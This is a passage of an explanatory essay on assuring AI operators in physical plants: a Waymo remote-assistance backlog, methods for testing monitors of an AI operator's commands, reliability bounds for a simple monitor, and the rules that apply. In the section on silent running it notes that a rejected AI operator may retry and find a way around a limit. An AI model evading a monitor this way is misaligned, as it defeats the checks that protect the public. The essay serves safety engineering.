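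A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 6, so nearly every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. The workers are as fast and accurate as before, and each car's request is reasonable, but each request now delays every car behind it in the queue.

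Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Both criticisms seem right. Stopping to ask was safe for a single car, but it relied on remote workers whom hundreds of cars could need at once.

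Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. In a regional power cut, its cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Skipping these requests removes the bottleneck, but also a human check when the streets are most unusual. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars handle traffic lights that are out well, though Waymo doesn't say how many a person had confirmed.

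A company that supervised AI operators at thirty waterworks from one control room would face the same problem. After a regional storm, unfamiliar water conditions might trigger requests for help from all thirty within the same hour. The company would need enough staff to handle those requests, or a backup controller at each waterworks that could keep it running safely until someone responded.

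## Testing the checks, and the rules that require them

A check at the waterworks is only as useful as its coverage, the share of wrong commands it catches, and coverage is hard to measure. Staff can count a check's alarms and, with some work, find out which were false. They can't count its misses from the log, because a wrong command that gets through looks the same there as a correct one. To measure coverage, engineers need to test the check with commands they already know are wrong.

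### Planting errors

The quickest way to get wrong commands for testing a check is to create them deliberately. Engineers copy a few days of commands from the waterworks, alter 1,000 of them, and run the check on the altered copy with no pump connected. If the check stops 930 of the 1,000, its measured coverage is 93 per cent, and chance would rarely shift that figure by more than two percentage points.

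The mix of errors can shift a check's measured catch rate much further. A check that catches 99 per cent of slips and 40 per cent of mistakes will catch 93 per cent of planted errors if nine in ten of them are slips. In service, it will catch only about 70 per cent of errors if slips and mistakes are equally common.

Engineers tend to plant slips, such as a changed unit, digit or device name, because these are easy to make. If an engineer changes a dose from 2 litres an hour to 4 but leaves the AI operator's plan as it was, any check that compares the command with the plan will catch the change. The same check would miss the dirty sensor error, where the reading, the plan and the command all agree. Even the mistakes that engineers plant are often too easy to catch. Planted errors also come from people who think much like the check's designers, so a hazard that the designers overlooked is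 probably missing from the test too. In service, the AI operator's self-check has already removed many of the obvious errors, and Tsui found that the errors models make and leave uncorrected are hard to catch.

A better test is to introduce a fault and let the AI operator make its own error. Engineers can connect the operator to a simulated waterworks, lower the chlorine reading a little each day, as dirt on the sensor would, and record its commands. Any errors will come with the operator's own reasons and will have passed its self-check. This method takes more runs, since many produce no error, and the engineers still choose the faults. They also have to repeat the test whenever the operator changes, because a new version will make different errors.

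Tests of conventional safety devices can be too easy as well. A worker may test the float switch by lifting the float by hand, which confirms that the switch cuts the power but not that the float still floats. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, distinguish hidden failures that a periodic test can find from those that only a real emergency reveals. In one of their examples, the test can find nine in ten hidden failures, engineers run it every six months, and the device stays in service for eight years. A failure that the test can find lasts three months on average. One that it can't find persists until the device leaves service, which is four years on average. Out of ten hidden failures, the nine that the test can find therefore leave the plant unprotected for a total of 27 months on average, and the one that it can't find adds another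 48 months, nearly two-thirds of the unprotected time.

### Replaying incidents and running silently

Engineers can test a check on errors from a real incident instead of invented ones. They can feed it the recorded readings and commands and see whether it raises an alarm, and how long before the harm. Uber did something similar when it tested its revised software on a simulation of the Arizona crash.

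Most plants have had few serious incidents, though, and the engineers know how each one ended. If a waterworks has records of twelve, its engineers can adjust the threshold until the check catches all twelve, but this shows only that such a threshold exists. They would learn more by adjusting the check on eight incidents and then testing it once on the other four. Even then, a check that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would catch all four about one time in twenty.

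A recording also stops being valid once the check would have acted. It can show that the alarm would have sounded at 10:04, but only a simulator can show what the plant would have done after the pump stopped. Most recorded incidents involve people or conventional controllers, and Bloomfield and Rushby caution that human accidents aren't necessarily good models for the failures of an autonomous system.

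In silent running, the monitor receives the live readings and commands and logs what it would have done, but cannot act. Over 90 days at the waterworks, it would process 90,000 commands, nearly all of them correct. The staff would get a good estimate of how often it raises false alarms in real conditions, including the noise and gaps in the data that simulators tend to leave out.

They would learn much less about the monitor's misses. About 90 of the commands will be wrong, but nobody knows which. If the monitor catches 81, the other nine are among the roughly 89,000 commands that raised no alarm. A worker who re-examined 20 of those a day, and judged every one correctly, would find a miss about once in 500 days.

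Two monitors running silently side by side give a better estimate. Suppose monitor A flags 60 commands that are wrong, monitor B flags 45, and 30 are on both lists. B found half of the errors on A's list. If it also found half of all errors, the total is 45 / 0.5 = 90. Together the monitors found 75, so both missed about 15. This assumes that the monitors miss errors independently. If the same cases are hard for both, as is often true of AI models, B will do better on A's list than on errors in general, and they will both have missed more than 15.

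A silent monitor also never rejects anything, so the AI operator never retries and never finds a way around a limit. Silent running therefore can't measure how much the retries would reduce coverage. Engineers can deal with this by giving the monitor power gradually, first to alert a person, then to hold commands, and finally to stop pumps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a similar progression for the AI systems themselves, with testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems with real hardware but no live production, and last in the working plant.

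### How many trials are enough

Suppose a check has passed n trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, the solution is close to

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher p, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95 per cent of the time. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it shrinks slowly.

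| Claim | Failure-free trials needed | Time at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The check has 90% coverage | 30 wrong commands | 1 month |
| The check has 99% coverage | 300 wrong commands | 10 months |
| The check has 99.9% coverage | 3,000 wrong commands | 8 years |
| At most one command in a million does harm | 3 million commands | 8 years |

The last two rows take equally long because one command in 1,000 is wrong. A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 4,700 wrong commands instead of 3,000.

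With planted errors, they could run 3,000 trials in an afternoon, but the formula holds only if the trials are representative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers must draw the trials at random from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly. They must also rule out effects that build up over time, such as a memory that slowly fills. Three thousand variations on a single error, such as a wrong unit, are closer to one trial repeated 3,000 times than to 3,000 separate trials. Trials from ordinary operation are representative almost by definition, but to collect enough of them the waterworks would have to run the same AI operator for eight years, and few suppliers leave a model unchanged for even one year.

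Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. Flight-critical functions on airliners must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion-hour test would take some 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the designers of a European reactor planned for Britain claimed its combined safety systems would fail at most once in a billion demands. By the 3/n rule, testing that claim would take three billion trials.

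Aircraft nevertheless get certified, and their safety record supports the practice. Before testing, the engineers have good reasons to think the software contains few or no faults, because they understand how it works and have examined it closely. Without such reasons, n hours free of failure give only about an even chance of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if the engineers are already 95 per cent confident that there are no faults, the same n hours make another 10n likely to be free of failure. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without failure would support confidence in that year, and each year's experience would then support confidence in the next.

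Philip Koopman has criticised this year-by-year method when it rests on tests and experience alone, though he accepts it when there is justified confidence at the outset. That confidence is missing for an AI operator, so the waterworks would be relying on a clean record without knowing why it was clean.

A plant can still learn more from each year by counting less serious events. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *safety performance indicators*, which track claims that matter less than the safety limit. If the limit for a self-driving car is never to hit a pedestrian, the indicator might be how often the car passes within a metre of one. The waterworks could count how often the chlorine exceeds 1.2 milligrams per litre, even if it never reaches the limit of 2. A rising count would show that something is going wrong long before anyone is harmed, but not how often harm will follow.

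All these tests assume that the engineers gave the check the right task. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from poor verification, the stage at which engineers establish that software meets its specification, even though the methods used are fairly elementary, mostly code reviews and testing. The failures came from the earlier decision about what the system must do to be safe. The designers of MCAS, for example, hadn't accounted for the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, engineers at a waterworks could test their check against a limit of 2 milligrams for years without finding out that the limit should depend on the weather.

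### The two shutdown systems of Sizewell B

Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to support stronger claims than testing allows. It grew out of work on the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, when one of them helped to assess the reactor's protection systems. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, so it instead had to meet a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 *demands*, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The hard-wired secondary system was so much simpler that engineers might reasonably claim it had no design faults.

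An assessor can ask how likely such a system is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it is used. They prefer this word to "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed written requirements, which may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that the system is perfect, so it is only *possibly* perfect.

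Let p_A be the probability that the primary system fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the secondary system is imperfect. If the primary system works, the reactor shuts down. If the secondary system is perfect, the reactor shuts down as well. The reactor can keep running only if the primary system fails and the secondary system is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does. This gives

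P(no shutdown) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The probabilities can be multiplied, as they could for a simple guard, because a fault in the secondary system is present either on every demand or on none. Knowing that it is present therefore doesn't help predict whether the primary system will mishandle a particular demand.

The assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, however, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the primary system fails a test, perhaps nobody understood what the reactor needed, and then the secondary system may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such common causes in a term C, so that the bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. With the values they consider plausible, it is

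0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. If the engineers made the secondary system a hundred times less likely to contain a fault, the bound would fall only to 0.0000101, because C would remain.

The engineers must still justify their value of p_B. The best evidence is a very simple design, ideally with a computer-checked proof, and tests without any failure. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers have to replace the whole system.

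Successful tests help less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues show that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of them doesn't increase confidence in perfection. A system that fails once in a trillion demands would almost certainly pass every test that anyone could run, and it isn't perfect. They therefore propose *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny value ε. Testing can support this more easily, but ε has to be added to the bound, which becomes

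ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that the system isn't even quasi-perfect. A reactor might have 100 demands in a working life of 50 years. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the secondary system would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through that life without a failure. But with the same p_A and p_B as before, and leaving out common causes, the bound would be about 0.00011, eleven times the 0.00001 for possible perfection. An ε of one in a million would bring it down to 0.000011.

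### A simple monitor beside an AI operator

A shutdown system acts only on demand, but an AI operator acts continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour. Let f be the rate at which the operator itself causes a breach of a safety limit, and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect. In a short time δt, the operator causes a breach with probability f × δt. A perfect monitor always detects the breach, and Littlewood and Rushby again assume that an imperfect one detects nothing. The probability of an undetected failure is therefore at most f × δt × q, and dividing by δt gives a rate of at most f × q.

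The AI operator and the monitor may also share a sensor, a power supply or a data connection. If failures of these shared mechanisms defeat both at a rate m, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ m + f × q.

Suppose the AI operator breaks a limit 0.001 times an hour, the monitor has a probability of 0.001 of being imperfect, and the shared rate is 0.00001 per hour. The bound is

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011 per hour.

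The AI operator would break a limit about nine times a year without a monitor. With one, an undetected failure should occur no more than about once in ten years. The shared mechanisms cause ten-elevenths of the remaining undetected failures, so further work would be most useful there.

| Improvement | Bound per hour | Average time between undetected failures, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000011 | 10 years |
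| AI operator breaks limits a tenth as often | 0.0000101 | 11 years |
| Monitor a tenth as likely to be imperfect | 0.0000101 | 11 years |
| Shared failures a tenth as frequent | 0.000002 | 57 years |

A second level sensor would help this plant far more than a much better AI model would. Littlewood and Rushby think suitable design can make the shared rate very small.

False alarms have a separate bound, which a better AI operator does not lower, because only the monitor can raise an alarm. If false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby want the probability that the monitor could ever raise one to be as low as one in a million. About one in 1,000 may be enough if the engineers have tested the monitor thoroughly and found no false alarms.

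A perfect monitor is perfect only at detecting the condition engineers gave it, and a proof about its code won't make that condition match the danger any better. For the float switch, the condition matches the danger almost exactly, but a limit on chlorine matches it less well. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the quality of the match varies from case to case, so the match has a degree of reliability and can't be perfect.

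### Why a learned monitor can't easily claim the bound

The bound gives credit only for the possibility that the monitor has no faults. A learned monitor usually loses this credit in its first serious test. The best checker in the study by Peng and colleagues was wrong about one time in ten. Once anyone has seen a monitor miss an error, q is 1, and the bound becomes

0.00001 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.00101 per hour,

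which is no better than having no monitor. In reality it may catch most errors, but the engineers then have to argue from its measured coverage. That takes representative trials, and a count of the errors that defeat both the AI operator and the monitor.

A clean test record would strengthen the case for trusting a learned monitor, but the case would still lack the other kind of evidence, an understanding of how the monitor works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such an understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Researchers can prove that slight changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but so far only for fairly simple networks. Such a proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right.

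Very small learned monitors may be an exception. If a network's only inputs are the water level in whole millimetres up to 5 metres and the pump speed in whole per cent, a program could test all of the roughly 505,000 combinations. But anyone who can list the right answer for every combination can use that list in the monitor instead of the network.

Learned monitors are still useful in front of a simple one. Nuclear plants commonly have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in early and keeps the plant operating, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a learned monitor in the middle. At the waterworks, a learned monitor that caught 89 per cent of the commands that would break a limit would lower the bound only from 0.000011 to 0.0000101. But the simple monitor would have to stop the plant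 about once a year instead of nine times, so the staff would be less tempted to switch that monitor off.

### Advice and binding rules

Few of the documents on AI in industrial control are binding, and the main law among them doesn't apply yet.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Published December 2025 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI | Law, but these duties apply from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU |
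| IEC 61508, second edition | Current, with a third edition due in early 2027 | Anyone bound to it by a law, a regulator or a contract |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Nobody, since it only describes methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 still a draft in April 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Certification rules for airliners | In force | Aircraft manufacturers |

CISA wrote its guidance with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers *operational technology* (OT), the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

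This doesn't rule out an AI operator. A language model could presumably choose a pump speed at the waterworks, as long as something else decided whether the water level was safe. The chlorine dose is a harder case, because choosing it is both ordinary control and a decision about safety. A cautious reader of the guidance wouldn't let the language model choose it.

Much of the agencies' other advice concerns checks. They want plant owners to know how many false alarms to expect relative to real ones, and to set thresholds for returning the plant to control without AI. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before the staff notice. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses, and logging the AI's decisions under a separate identity, which would let engineers replaying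 an incident tell which commands came from the AI. But the guidance doesn't specify what coverage the checks need or how many trials to run, so a plant could follow all of it and still not know how often its checks fail.

The EU AI Act will set binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records, make their systems suitably accurate and robust, and test them against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The Act lets suppliers set the thresholds. It also requires human oversight, and overseers are expected to be aware of automation bias. But human oversight is little guarantee that errors will be caught, because people who approve a coding agent's commands miss most of the dangerous ones.

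These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start in 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that not every AI system in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. A tool that only schedules maintenance at the waterworks, for example, might not. Until 2 December 2027, a European waterworks can install an AI operator without meeting these duties, though drinking water safety law still applies.

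### Standards for functional safety

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. It requires engineers to estimate the probability that a random hardware failure, such as a burnt-out relay, will stop a safety function from working when it is needed. An AI operator's wrong belief about a chlorine sensor is not a random hardware failure, so even a very low estimate would not account for it.

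The current edition dates from 2010, long before large language models. The next is due in early 2027 and will deal with AI explicitly, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The drafts sort AI software into classes. Roughly, class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. For class II they need additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. A draft from the British standards body BSI applies the standard to class I directly, and to class II together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of the software part, also from BSI, mentions class III as well, so the treatment of that class seems unsettled. A large language model would probably fall into class III, or at best class II.

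For now, engineers have ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. The second case is easier under the existing standard, because the float switch can meet that standard whatever controls the pump.

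### Nuclear and aviation regulators

Nuclear and aviation rules on software predate AI operators, but they show what regulators in these fields accept as evidence. In Britain, assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence looks. For faults common to several channels of a nuclear system, the limit recommended to assessors is 1 in 100,000, according to Littlewood and Rushby, who took their value of C from this practice. The limit is not law, but a designer who wants a licence can hardly ignore it. An assessor who follows this practice would be sceptical of a claim that a single AI operator fails once in a million commands.

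Aviation rules do allow very low figures. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual figure, less than one failure in a billion hours, with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If ten systems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures, so each must meet that figure. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

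Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. An AI supplier therefore couldn't get a model approved once and sell it for every aircraft. The manufacturer would have to show that the model is safe in its role, alongside the other systems on board. Regulators can also order repairs after an incident, or ground a fleet, as the US regulator did with the 737 MAX.

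The aviation guidelines set levels of rigor for developing software, with level A the highest. Littlewood and Rushby report that a function needing level A can already combine a main system developed only to level C with a monitor developed to level A. An AI operator would have difficulty meeting even level C, since the process assumes that engineers can trace what the software does back to written requirements. A monitor as simple as the one on the balancing tank would not have this difficulty.
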